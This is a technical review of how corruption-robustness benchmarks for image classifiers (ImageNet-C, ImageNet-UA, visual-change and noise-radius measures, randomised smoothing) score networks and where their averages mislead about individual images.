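Researchers can also train a network for a test that adapts to it. Zhang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images from their own program. Its score rose from 57.82 to 78.61, even though new test images were generated against the trained network. Its clean accuracy fell from 95.38% to 87.41%. Generating new images prevents a network from fitting particular images, but the network can still fit the generator's style. DAT may owe some of its lead to a similar advantage, because VQGAN also alters a coded version of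 the image.

Li and colleagues also consider ImageNet-C outdated and introduced another fixed set, LAION-C, in response. Using a fixed set keeps scores comparable, but researchers can tune their methods to the new set as well.

### ImageNet-UA

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) had already combined weather effects with a search for distortions that fool the classifier. Its benchmark, ImageNet-UA, uses six kinds of distortion: fog, snow, JPEG compression, elastic stretching, a patterned noise called Gabor noise, and pixel changes with a limited total size.

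ImageNet-C's fog program draws its cloud pattern at random. In ImageNet-UA, the tester picks a wrong class at random, and the program takes 200 steps to adjust the numbers that generate the cloud, pushing the classifier towards that class. For snow, it adjusts the intensity and direction of the flakes. In the published examples, random fog and snow had little effect, while the optimised versions caused confident errors, although the optimised snowflakes were fainter than the random ones.

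The score for a distortion *A* covers six sizes, ε₁ to ε₆:

$$\text{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

Acc is the classifier's accuracy, and ATA is the best accuracy that Kang and colleagues reached by training a network against the same distortion. The formula resembles the corruption error, but its baseline is a strong defence instead of AlexNet, and a higher score is better. The final score, mUAR, is the average over the six distortions.

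Kang and colleagues used it to check the most common defence, which trains a network on worst-case changes with a limit on how much any pixel value may change. On 100 ImageNet classes, an ordinary ResNet-50 had an mUAR of 14.0. Raising the training limit from 4 to 32 steps, on the scale of 0 to 255, improved the score against that same kind of change from 72.1 to 88.1 but lowered the mUAR from 42.3 to 31.8. A tester who measured only small pixel changes would therefore have preferred the network with the lower mUAR. Training with a limit on the overall size of the change instead gave an mUAR of 50.7. AugMix, which involves no adversarial training, raised the mUAR of another ResNet-50 from 13.2 to 23.2.

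OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019), a summary of the work, warns that testing too narrow a range of sizes can reverse such conclusions. It recommends the widest range at which people can still recognise the pictures. ImageNet-UA sets this range for a whole distortion type, so it adapts the direction of the perturbation to each image but not the maximum size, and a permitted amount of fog may still hide the boat completely.

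### Different images for each classifier

On ImageNet-C, all classifiers label the same pictures. In a test that adapts the perturbations to the classifier, each classifier gets its own pictures, so one may score better only because the search for perturbations that cause errors worked less well.

Testing every classifier on images generated against one of them puts that one at a disadvantage. Zhang and colleagues compared an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with one that receives only greyscale pictures. On images generated against the ordinary network, the greyscale network scored higher, 66.06 to 57.79. On images generated against the greyscale network, the ordinary network scored higher, 67.48 to 44.76. It is fairer to test each network on images generated against it, and the ordinary network then scores higher, 57.79 to 44.76.

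This comparison is sound only if the search is about equally effective against both networks. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, a much expanded version of the ImageNet-UA paper, report a case where it was not. Under a standard search for small pixel changes, a DINOv2 network labelled 15.3% of ImageNet pictures correctly. A stronger combination of searches reduced its accuracy to 0.0%, but lowered that of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 only from 38.9% to 33.8%.

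Zhang and colleagues defend their score by showing that it closely follows accuracy when nine networks label one shared set of altered images. This is weak support, because on a shared set the score is that accuracy divided by clean accuracy, which varied only from 90.91% to 95.38%. A better argument is that the leading methods kept the same order with four other image generators, with DeepAugment plus AugMix first, AugMix second and DeepAugment third.

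Small differences in the score mean little, however, because a CIFAR-10 ResNet with a clean accuracy of 95.38% has scores of 51.69, 54.17 and 57.80 in different experiments in the paper. The mCE of a given network on the saved ImageNet-C files does not vary like this.

*CNS-Bench* (2025) offers a compromise. All classifiers label images from the same benchmark, but the shifts vary continuously in strength, and the paper reports the distribution of the points at which classifiers fail. The rankings still change with the type and strength of the shift, so a shared set of images does not by itself produce a single ranking.

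### Errors in the label check

If the vote on the label accepts a picture that no longer shows the object, the tester counts an unavoidable error against the classifier. If it rejects a picture that is still clear, the search stops early and the test is too easy.

Zhang and colleagues found the second kind of error when they made the steps a hundred times larger. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, the check rejected 52% of the altered primate pictures but only about 5% of the dogs. A ResNet-18 then scored 62.21 on primates and 17.98 on dogs, probably because only the easy primate pictures had passed. They attribute the problem to the uneven mix of internet pictures CLIP learned from. At the normal step size, the check accepted altered versions of all the pictures, and the primate score fell to 27.11, while the dog score was 18.09.

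They reply that a group of foundation models is less biased than a fixed dataset, and support this with a proof that models trained on many datasets estimate the true distribution with less variance. But the proof assumes that the datasets' biases are independent and average to zero. Models trained on similar web pictures probably share some biases, which voting cannot remove. The test also cannot perturb an image beyond what the voting models recognise, so it is less useful for classifiers that are as good as those models.

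People can check the labels instead. Kaufmann and colleagues showed pictures with optimised distortions to paid raters, who chose from a list of classes or marked the picture as too corrupted. The majority vote of four raters was right for 95.4% of clean pictures and 91.2% of distorted ones. It was right for only 80.2% of pictures with the glitch distortion, which shifts colours within horizontal bars. The raters earned five cents per label, so checking 50,000 pictures this way would cost $10,000, and the tester would have to pay again for every new classifier.

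### Rare failures and common ones

A search can find a failure that almost never happens by chance. Kaufmann and colleagues tested this with eight distortions, first with random settings and then with settings optimised against the classifier. All the networks in the table are ResNet-50s. The last two were trained on worst-case pixel changes, with a limit on either the overall change or the change to any one pixel value.

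| Training method | mCE (lower is better) | Accuracy, random distortions | Accuracy, optimised distortions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.7 | 55.2 | 1.6 |
| AugMix | 65.7 | 59.1 | 3.5 |
| DeepAugment | 61.1 | 60.2 | 3.0 |
| Worst-case, overall limit | 89.0 | 43.2 | 13.9 |
| Worst-case, per-pixel limit | 85.1 | 40.6 | 10.0 |

The networks with the worst mCE scores also do worst on random distortions, but they do best on optimised ones. The company that sorts a million photographs a month should choose DeepAugment from this list. A company whose users deliberately alter pictures to get past a filter has reason to choose a network trained on worst-case changes, although even the best of these labels only 13.9% of the optimised pictures correctly.

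Kaufmann and colleagues also compared their search with 1,000 random tries per image. Accuracy was 74.1% after the random tries and 7.2% after the search, so for at least two thirds of the images the search found a failure that the random tries had missed. If the tries were independent, an image classified correctly in all 1,000 probably fails on fewer than 0.3% of random tries.

Supporters of adapted tests can rightly answer that a failure rate under random settings doesn't measure how often a classifier fails in the real world, because nobody chose those settings to match real fog or snow. Searching for a perturbation for each image doesn't measure this either. A probability measured for each image, as in *PRoA*, does give a failure rate, but only for the distribution of perturbations that the tester has assumed.

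### Describing failures in words

*SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) searches for failures that people can describe in words. The tester specifies a requirement, such as that a car must not accelerate when another vehicle is close ahead in the same lane. The tester also provides images on which the network meets the requirement and a tree of features that should not matter, such as the other vehicle's type and colour.

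A diffusion model, an image generator that can edit pictures on written instructions, then changes one feature and leaves the rest alone. Another model answers questions about the pictures that caused failures, to find what they have in common. The next round of edits concentrates on those features.

In the driving example, replacing the vehicle ahead caused failures, so the program then changed only its colour or only its type. Blue, green and teal vehicles consistently caused failures, although teal was not in the original tree. Among the types, trucks caused the most failures. A dust storm caused failures in a network that detects large rocks in pictures from Mars rovers, and the available data contained none.

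A description like this makes it easier to judge whether a failure is rare. A carmaker can count blue vehicles on the road, but nobody can say how often a particular optimised fog pattern will occur. The label check is still a weak point, because the method works only if changing a supposedly irrelevant feature leaves the rest of the requirement satisfied. If an edit also moved the vehicle ahead into another lane, accelerating might no longer be a mistake.

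## Whether one severity setting is the same test for every image

Adding the same amount of light to two photographs can make objects in a bright one fade into white and objects in a dark one easier to see. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) use this example in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* to argue that a corruption's parameters are a poor measure of its strength. At severity 5, ImageNet-C adds 0.5 to the brightness of every photograph, which may turn a snow scene almost white and make a street at dusk clearer. An error on the snow scene may then be unavoidable, but an error on the street scene is the classifier's fault.

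### Visual change

Hu and colleagues measure what a corruption does to each picture. They use Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), an existing image-quality formula that compares a corrupted picture with its original. VIF estimates how much information a person could extract from the corrupted picture and divides it by the amount a person could extract from the original. It is 1 if the corruption removes nothing, close to 0 if it removes almost everything, and above 1 if it improves the picture. For an original *x* and a corrupted copy *x*′, the visual change is

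$$\Delta_v(x,x')=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if }\ \text{VIF}(x,x')>1\\[2pt] 1-\text{VIF}(x,x') & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

They also set it to 0 if a second formula rates the change as invisible to people.

VIF splits a picture into patterns of different sizes. It assumes that a corruption weakens each pattern and adds Gaussian noise to it, and that the eye and brain add a little noise of their own. In a simplified version with a single pattern, let *S* be the variance of the pattern, *N* that of the noise in the eye and brain, and *V* that of the noise from the corruption. Then

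$$\text{VIF}=\frac{\log\big(1+S/(N+V)\big)}{\log\big(1+S/N\big)}$$

The same noise causes a larger visual change in a picture with less contrast. Suppose *N* is 1 and the corruption adds noise with *V* = 4 to two photographs. The photograph of a zebra's bold stripes, with *S* = 16, has a VIF of 0.51 and a visual change of 0.49. The photograph of a white boat on a grey sea, with *S* = 4, has a VIF of 0.37 and a visual change of 0.63.

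### How much change people tolerate

Hu and colleagues then measured how much visual change people can tolerate. About 2,000 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk each saw a picture for a fifth of a second and said whether it showed a car. The pictures had been altered in one of eight ways, and five people judged each one. Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. For each type of change, the researchers sorted the answers by the amount of visual change and looked for the level at which accuracy fell significantly below accuracy on the originals. They did the same for consistency, which is how often the answer for a changed picture matched the answer for its original.

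The table gives the largest visual change that people tolerated on each measure. A dash marks combinations that the experiment didn't include.

| Change | ImageNet, accuracy | ImageNet, consistency | CIFAR-10, accuracy | CIFAR-10, consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | – | – |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
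| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| RGB (colour channels) | 0.82 | 0.67 | – | – |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | – | – |

People were as accurate on ImageNet photographs with added frost as on the originals up to a visual change of 0.84, and as consistent as on barely changed pictures up to 0.91. (For brightness, the paper's text gives 0.80 and 0.86, but its table gives 0.87.) Random subsets of 60% of the ImageNet pictures gave similar results, so the ranges probably apply to other ImageNet photographs too. They don't apply to CIFAR-10, whose tiny pictures look blurred even before they are corrupted.

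The same amount of visual change makes images harder for people to recognise with some types of change than with others. The ImageNet limits for accuracy run from 0.48 for colour jitter to 0.98 for defocus blur, so a tester can't use one level of visual change for all types. The limits would probably be lower for a harder task, since people can spot a car in a picture too blurred for them to tell two breeds of dog apart.

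Hu and colleagues turn these ranges into requirements for classifiers. A classifier must be at least as accurate on frosted pictures with a visual change of up to 0.84 as on clean ones. For changes of up to 0.91, it must keep its answers as often as it does on barely changed pictures. They tested 13 networks on the car task, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. But the shortfalls on ImageNet were tiny. On Gaussian noise, ResNet-50 labelled 99.53% of the originals and 99.08% of the noisy pictures correctly. Telling cars from other things is so easy for these networks that their ranking depends on tenths of a percentage point.

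The shortfalls were larger on CIFAR-10. The JPEG images in CIFAR-10-C cover only part of the range that people tolerate. RLAT had the best accuracy of seven networks on those images, but its accuracy fell by 4.8 points over the whole range, compared with 2.1 points for the best network. ImageNet-C also covers only part of the tolerated range for Gaussian noise, defocus blur and frost, but its brightness images go beyond what people tolerate. A single benchmark can therefore be too easy on some corruption types and unfair on others.

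### Accuracy over the whole range of visual change

Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, largely the same group, replaced the five severities with the full range of visual change from 0 to 1. Their measure, visually-continuous corruption robustness, is the average accuracy over that range, with every level counting equally:

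$$R_a=\int_0^1 P\big(f(x')=y\ \big|\ \Delta_v(x,x')=v\big)\,dv$$

Here *f* is the classifier, *y* the correct label, and *v* a level of visual change. To estimate the integral, a program picks a random photograph and a random strength, applies the corruption and calculates the visual change. After producing 50,000 corrupted photographs, it sorts them into 40 bins by visual change and finds the accuracy in each bin. It then fits a smooth curve that starts at the clean accuracy and never rises. The score is the area under this curve. A second version measures consistency by replacing the correct label with the classifier's prediction on the original photograph.

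The equal weights are a convention. Shen and colleagues suggest choosing other weights to suit the application, such as giving heavy snow more weight for a network that will be used in the Arctic.

The new test set uses nine corruptions from ImageNet-C, four from the image-editing library Albumentations, and uniform noise. The table shows the percentage of the range of visual change that the nine ImageNet-C corruptions cover in the original benchmark and in the new test set. A bin of that range counts as covered if it contains at least 20 pictures.

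| Corruption | Covered by ImageNet-C (%) | Covered by the new test set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 43.6 | 87.2 |
| Shot noise | 46.2 | 59.0 |
| Impulse noise | 38.5 | 64.1 |
| Defocus blur | 53.8 | 92.3 |
| Glass blur | 33.3 | 94.9 |
| Gaussian blur | 56.4 | 97.4 |
| Motion blur | 33.3 | 97.4 |
| Frost | 43.6 | 100 |
| Brightness | 59.0 | 100 |

ImageNet-C has five times as many pictures per corruption as the new set, but they cluster around a few levels of visual change. Its Gaussian noise pictures almost all have a visual change above 0.5, so the benchmark barely tests light noise. The new set also has gaps, mainly at low levels of shot noise and impulse noise, because these corruptions become severe very quickly as their parameters increase. The fitted curve fills the gaps between the clean accuracy and the first covered bin, so the score in that range is partly a guess.

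Some rankings changed once the test covered the range of noise levels. On Gaussian noise, two versions of a network called NoisyMix had almost the same accuracy on ImageNet-C, but the newer one had a larger area under its curve. SIN, which was trained only on photographs redrawn in other visual styles, did better on ImageNet-C than a version also trained on ordinary photographs, but had a smaller area. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the lack of light noise in ImageNet-C. The explanation is plausible because a network that is good on ordinary photographs should do well on lightly noisy ones. But the ranking by area also depends on giving every noise level equal weight.

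Networks also ranked differently by accuracy than by consistency. On Gaussian noise, DeiT-B, a vision transformer, had a larger area for accuracy than an adversarially trained ConvNeXt but a smaller area for consistency.

### The comparison with people

Shen and colleagues also plotted the curves from human answers. Their 7,718 participants on Mechanical Turk saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories. They gave about 70,000 answers on corrupted pictures and 50,000 on originals. The researchers converted the predictions of 21 networks to the same 16 categories.

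To compare a network with people, they take the area under the human curve, *A*ʰ, and the part of it that lies above the network's curve, *A*ʰ⁻ᵐ. The human-relative index is

$$\text{HMRI}=1-\frac{A^{h-m}}{A^{h}}$$

The first index equals 1 if the network does at least as well as people at every level. A second index measures how far the network's curve rises above the human curve.

None of the 21 networks reached an accuracy score of 1 on Gaussian or uniform noise, and they fell furthest short on blur. The published scores imply a human area of about 0.84 for median blur, 0.81 for frost and 0.82 for glass blur. An ordinary ResNet-50 had areas of 0.53, 0.43 and 0.47 respectively. Three networks, including DINOv2, matched people's consistency on Gaussian noise at every level. These three were also more accurate than people when the visual change was above 0.85, where human accuracy falls quickly.

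The gap may have narrowed since then, because the networks date from 2024 or earlier. The short viewing time also makes the test harder for people than the LAION-C experiment, where they had 2.5 seconds per picture and the best network still beat them.

People's accuracy followed nearly the same curve for all four kinds of noise, and nearly the same curve for five of the kinds of blur. Researchers could therefore measure people on one kind from each group and reuse the results for the rest of that group. Networks did better on uniform noise than on Gaussian noise once the visual change exceeded 0.8.

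Shen and colleagues also retrained two networks on about 12,000 pictures made with their own method. ResNet-50's area rose from 0.43 to 0.58 for frost and from 0.47 to 0.65 for glass blur. They take this as evidence that ImageNet-C had missed weaknesses, but the evidence is weak because training on a corruption usually improves results on that corruption, whatever the benchmark covers.

### The curve is still an average over images

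Measuring visual change accounts for one severity setting altering some photographs more than others, but each point on the curve is still an average over photographs, like the error on one ImageNet-C setting. The new test set provides less information about a single photograph than ImageNet-C does, because it has about one corrupted version of each photograph per corruption type, while ImageNet-C has five.

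The mix of photographs also changes from level to level. The program draws the strength at random, independently of the image, so a low-contrast photograph such as the boat reaches a high visual change more often than the zebra does. The bins near 1 therefore contain more photographs like the boat, and the curve may fall partly because of this and partly because of the extra damage.

A tester could avoid both problems by corrupting every photograph at every level of visual change, but would have to search for the right strength for each photograph. Shen and colleagues describe a way to spread the pictures more evenly over the levels, but think it takes too much computation because it needs repeated rounds of fitting and sampling.

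### One noise radius for a whole dataset

Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, let the dataset determine the strength of the noise. They find the two most similar images with different labels and take half the distance between them as the radius ε. They then add random noise within that radius to every test image and calculate the relative change in accuracy, which they call minimal separation corruption robustness (MSCR):

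$$\varepsilon=\frac{1}{2}\min_{y_i\neq y_j}\text{dist}(x_i,x_j),\qquad \text{MSCR}=\frac{\text{Acc}_{\varepsilon}-\text{Acc}_{\text{clean}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{clean}}}$$

Noise of this size can't move an image more than halfway to an image of another class. In principle, a classifier could therefore label every noisy image correctly without losing accuracy on the clean ones.

For CIFAR-10, the distance between two images is the largest difference in any single colour value. The closest pair with different labels is 54 steps apart on the scale of 0 to 255, so the radius is half that, 27 steps. An ordinary network's accuracy fell from 91.7% on clean images to 59.3% on noisy ones, an MSCR of about -35%. Training with noise of up to 0.07 on a scale of 0 to 1 raised the MSCR to about -0.4% but lowered clean accuracy by three points.

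A network trained with noise of up to 0.15 had the best MSCR, +2.7%, but its clean accuracy was only 82.0% and it labelled 84.2% of the noisy images correctly. The network trained with noise of up to 0.07 had a lower MSCR but labelled 88.3% of the noisy images correctly. MSCR divides by clean accuracy, so it can be higher for a network that is worse on both clean and noisy images.

The radius depends on a single pair of images, so if two photographs in a dataset of thousands happen to be very similar, all the others get the weak noise that suits that pair. Siedel and colleagues apply the same radius to every class. They tested a simple dataset of points on a plane and suggest that most of those points may be much further than the radius from the nearest point of the other class. Networks showed no sudden drop in accuracy near the radius. Siedel and colleagues recommend testing with known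 corruptions if the application has them. MSCR is therefore a way to choose a setting when the real corruptions are unknown, but it doesn't make that setting equally hard for every image.

### How even the severity steps are

Several papers from 2026 checked how much the five severities change pictures. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* applied 19 ImageNet-C-style corruptions to everyday photographs from COCO, an object-detection dataset. One of its measures is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels (dB), which compares pictures pixel by pixel. A lower value means more damage, and a fall of 3 dB means that the average squared change in the pixels has doubled. The table gives the average at each severity.

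| Corruption | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 22.3 | 19.0 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 10.6 |
| Brightness | 21.7 | 16.0 | 12.9 | 10.8 | 9.4 |
| Fog | 13.9 | 12.9 | 12.3 | 12.2 | 11.8 |
| Frost | 12.4 | 10.6 | 9.7 | 10.3 | 9.8 |
| Glass blur | 23.5 | 23.7 | 20.9 | 21.3 | 20.8 |
| Elastic transformation | 14.4 | 12.8 | 18.7 | 18.6 | 18.2 |
| JPEG compression | 28.1 | 27.2 | 26.7 | 25.5 | 24.4 |

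Gaussian noise increases in fairly even steps of about 3 dB. Brightness does most of its damage in the early steps, and fog changes pictures almost as much at severity 1 as at severity 5. Elastic transformation damages the pixels most at severity 2, the last level at which it mainly skews the whole picture. By this measure, JPEG compression at severity 5 is milder than Gaussian noise at severity 1.

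The measured damage also depends on the measure used. Fog at severity 1 and Gaussian noise at severity 4 are less than 1 dB apart. But LPIPS, a learned measure that compares the features a neural network extracts from two pictures, gives 0.21 for the fog and 0.60 for the noise, where higher means more damage. The paper uses its measurements to describe the pictures, not to predict how hard a task will be.

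Even when testers calibrate severities with such measures, the same level can be harder with one corruption type than with another. In *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026) tested three classifiers that first score a picture on named concepts and then use the scores to choose a label. They designed six new corruptions and adjusted the strengths until the average damage to 500 ImageNet pictures rose steadily within a chosen range. At severity 5, masking a large patch gave 11.8 dB and Gaussian noise gave 13.4 dB, so the mask changed the pixels more. But the classifiers labelled 47% to 54% of the masked pictures correctly and only 5% to 9% of the noisy ones. A mask destroys one region completely and leaves the rest untouched, while noise affects every part of the picture.

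*AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) reports a similar mismatch in tests of programs that look for missing people in drone photographs. At the highest severity, the simulated smoke and dust left almost the same contrast (0.0475 and 0.0489), but on one dataset the detector YOLOv11 found 39.1% of the people in the smoke and only 5.8% of those in the dust.

They also checked whether each corruption became stronger from one severity to the next, using a measure suited to that corruption, such as contrast for smoke. They averaged the measure over 20 photographs and warn that the order can be reversed for a single image because the corruptions are partly random. The same can happen in ImageNet-C, where a thin layer of frost at severity 2 may cover the boat in a photograph while a thicker layer at severity 3 leaves it visible.

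Images also differ in the size of the object. Vinaykumar and Kamasani scale motion blur to the size of the photograph, so at the highest severity the blur is 100 pixels long in one dataset and 16 in the other. Most people in both datasets take up an area of between 32 by 32 and 96 by 96 pixels, so the blur is longer than most of the people in the first dataset and shorter than most in the second. A similar difference arises in ImageNet-C between a close-up and a distant boat, because a given setting blurs both by the same number of pixels.

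### Whether higher severity is always harder

*VLM-RobustBench* tested whether vision-language models make more mistakes as severity rises from low to medium to high. For each model and corruption, it recorded a violation if accuracy fell more at low severity than at medium, or more at medium than at high. It found substantial violation rates and only a weak to moderate correlation between severity and loss of accuracy.

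The clearest case is glass blur, which, averaged over nine models, lowered scores most at low severity and least at high severity on both sets of questions. At low severity it lowered scores by 8.1 percentage points on MMBench, a set of questions that depend heavily on the pictures, while a strong reduction in brightness lowered them by only 1.6 points. This difference shows that severities are unequal across corruption types, and the glass blur results are evidence against the assumption that a higher severity is always harder.

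The violation rate probably overstates the problem. The benchmark uses 869 questions from MMBench, and a difference of one question between two severities is enough for a violation. Many mild corruptions lower a model's score by a point or less, so small reversals will often occur by chance. Fixing the random numbers makes the results repeatable, but the same reversals may not occur on other questions.

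The second set, MMMU-Pro, is harder to interpret because models can answer many of its questions without the picture. Removing the pictures lowered their scores by 11.9 points on average, compared with 46.7 on MMBench. One model did slightly better with corrupted pictures than with clean ones. The reversal for glass blur is more convincing than the overall rate because it is large and appears on both sets.

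### What a fidelity score leaves out

VIF is a model of human perception, and its accuracy limits any test based on it. In earlier studies, its scores agreed with people's opinions of image quality better than rival formulas did. But rating how good a picture looks is a different task from naming the object in it. VIF gives one score for the whole picture, regardless of where the object is. A patch of frost over a boat and a similar patch over the waves may produce similar scores, although only the first prevents a person from naming the boat.

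The formula also counts any change that improves a picture as no change. Such a change may still affect a classifier, for instance one trained on few pictures with very strong contrast.

VIF works only for corruptions that change pixels in place, such as noise, blur and brightness. If a corruption moves parts of the picture, the formula compares points that no longer match, and a person may hardly notice a shift that scores as severe. Shen and colleagues therefore left out geometric changes, and their test covers only eight of the 15 standard ImageNet-C types, plus Gaussian blur from the four extra ones. Learned measures such as LPIPS are an alternative that may handle more kinds of change, but their results depend on their training data in ways that are hard to predict.

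Drenkow and Unberath (2025), in *A Causal Framework for Aligning Image Quality Metrics and Deep Neural Network Robustness*, tested how well image quality scores predict whether a classifier will label each picture in ImageNet-C correctly. They used four scores that rate a picture without comparing it to the original, and three classifiers, including a ResNet-34. They measured the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success is ranked above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5. The results ranged from 0.48 to 0.60.

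These scores use less information than VIF, which compares each picture with its original, so VIF might do better. The result still suggests that pictures of equal quality can differ greatly in how hard they are for a classifier. Drenkow and Unberath note that difficulty depends on a picture's content and composition as well as the conditions under which it was taken.

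## Whether the average predicts how robust single images are

Testers already publish average errors on corrupted images, and they could save a lot of computation if a low average meant that each image was robust. For Gaussian noise, a formula links a classifier's error rate to the size of the smallest change to an image that makes the classifier fail. But the formula uses the error rate on noisy copies of a single image, and a published average combines the rates of thousands of images.

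### From noise errors to the nearest mistake

Take an image *x*₀ and make many copies of it, adding fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each. Let μ be the share of copies that the classifier mislabels, and let *E*, the error set, contain every picture that it mislabels. Ford and colleagues start with the simplest case, in which a flat boundary separates the error set from everything else, as it does for a linear classifier. The distance from the clean image to the nearest error is then

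$$d(x_0,E)=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and the distance is the square root of the summed squared changes to the pixel values. The formula does not include the number of pixels because only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can move a copy across it. That part is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, so if 1% of the copies cross, the boundary is 2.33σ away.

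With σ = 0.1, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of 0.233 to the nearest error. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a typical noisy copy is about 5.54 away from the original, more than 20 times as far. Spread evenly over the image, a change of 0.233 is about one step per value on the scale of 0 to 255. A classifier can therefore label 99% of visibly noisy copies of an image correctly and still fail after a change too small to see.

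Now suppose a test set contains two images, and the classifier mislabels 0.1% of the noisy copies of one and 1.9% of the copies of the other. The average error is again 1%, but the distances are 0.309 and 0.207. Putting the average error into the formula gives 0.233, which overstates the robustness of the weaker image and understates the average distance, 0.258. In a more extreme case, the classifier mislabels every noisy copy of one image in a hundred and no copies of the others. The average error is still 1%, but the distance is zero for that one image and unlimited for the rest.

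For boundaries of any other shape, Ford and colleagues use a classical theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Let *q* be the Gaussian distribution on ℝⁿ with mean 0 and variance σ²*I*, let *E* be a set in that space, and let μ be the probability that a random point from *q* lies in *E*. Write ε\* for the median distance from such a point to *E*. Then

$$\varepsilon^*_q(E)\;\begin{cases}=0 & \text{if }\ \mu\ge\tfrac12\\[2pt] \le-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

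and the two sides of the inequality are equal when *E* is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. Centring the noise on an image instead of on zero makes no difference.

If a classifier mislabels 1% of the copies at σ = 0.1, at least half of those copies must therefore lie within 0.233 of an error, whatever the classifier's design. The theorem concerns distances from the noisy copies, while the flat-boundary formula gives the distance from the clean image. The theorem also sets only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest error, so a high error rate in noise rules out a large distance, but a low rate does not guarantee one.

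### How closely real networks fit

Ford and colleagues checked the flat-boundary formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise strength at which the network mislabelled 1% of the noisy copies, then searched for the nearest error. The formula predicts that this error is at a distance of 2.33 times the noise strength, and most of the measurements were close to this. The network trained on worst-case perturbations deviated most, with errors further away than predicted. The paper plots medians for groups of 50 images, so the results are better evidence about groups than about any one image. The true distances may be shorter than those measured, because the search finds a nearby error but not necessarily the nearest.

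A single image can depart far from the formula, as one photograph of a panda shows. With noise of 0.08, the ImageNet network called 0.1% of the copies a miniature poodle, so the formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246. The search found one at 0.189, roughly as predicted. But a second search, which accepted any wrong class, found an image that the network called an indri, a kind of lemur, at 0.024, about a tenth of the distance predicted for the poodle.

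Ford and colleagues checked the theorem about noisy copies image by image. They drew 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and searched for an error near each copy. For all five networks, the median distances were close to the theoretical maximum, so a network's noise error predicted well how far its noisy copies were from an error. Noise error takes little compute to measure, so testers can use it to check proposed defences against adversarial perturbations. Several published ImageNet defences had only made errors harder for a search to find, and none of them improved accuracy in noise.

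The link between accuracy under noise and robustness to small perturbations can also fail for a whole network. On the MNIST handwritten digits, a network trained on worst-case perturbations withstood small perturbations better than an ordinary network. But under Gaussian noise it labelled only 78.2% of the digits correctly, while the ordinary network labelled 96.9% correctly. Earlier researchers had observed that the network trained on perturbations seems to turn grey values into black or white before it classifies a digit, so its decision boundary is far from flat.

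Error rates also differ greatly between images. For a CIFAR-10 network trained and tested with noise of 0.1, Ford and colleagues found that about 40% of the test images had an error rate of at least 0.1%. They rightly conclude that the errors do not come from just a few images, but the network hardly ever mislabels the other 60%. A network trained and tested with noise of 0.075 mislabelled 9.6% of the noisy test images, and one trained and tested with noise of 0.15 mislabelled 22.5%, so the average error at 0.1 is probably between these figures. Putting even 9.6% into the formula gives a distance of 0.13, but for the 60% of images with error rates below 0.1%, a flat boundary would be more than 0.309 away.

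### Averaging the distances instead

Randomised smoothing turns the same expression into a guarantee for one image. It builds a new classifier that labels an image by a vote among the original classifier's answers on noisy copies. If the winning class gets a share *p*ₐ of the vote, no change smaller than σΦ⁻¹(*p*ₐ) can alter the new classifier's answer. *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2021) credits this result to Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter. A vote of 99% at σ = 0.1 again gives 0.233. Nobody can test every possible noisy copy, so a program estimates the share from a sample, and the estimated guarantee generally grows with the sample size.

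Researchers often summarise these guarantees by the average certified radius over the test set. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) show in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that this average depends mostly on easy images, because an image's radius grows faster as its vote nears 100%. At σ = 0.1, raising an image's vote from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.076 to its radius, while raising another's from 50% to 60% adds only 0.025.

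*Average Certified Radius Is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* proves that even a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large average certified radius. An image's certified radius is the size of change below which the prediction is guaranteed to stay the same. A program that answers "cat" for every picture is right about every noisy copy of every cat, so the radius for cats has no limit. The paper also found that existing training methods had raised the average while making networks less robust on hard images. Training that discarded hard images and concentrated on easy ones reached the best average then reported on CIFAR-10. The paper recommends publishing how *p*ₐ, the probability that a noisy copy of an image is classified correctly, is distributed over the images. This would show both the images that almost never fail and those that fail half the time.

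### Corruption scores and stability scores

Averages are better at ranking networks than at predicting how robust single images are. ImageNet-P, the companion to ImageNet-C, measures the flip rate, which is how often a prediction changes between neighbouring frames of a slowly changing picture. Hendrycks and Dietterich also report a top-5 distance, which compares the ordered lists of the five most likely classes. It adds 2 if the two leading classes swap places and 1 if the fifth class drops out of the list. They divide both scores by AlexNet's, and lower is better.

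| Network | mCE | Mean flip rate | Mean top-5 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 93.5 | 74.9 | 83.9 |
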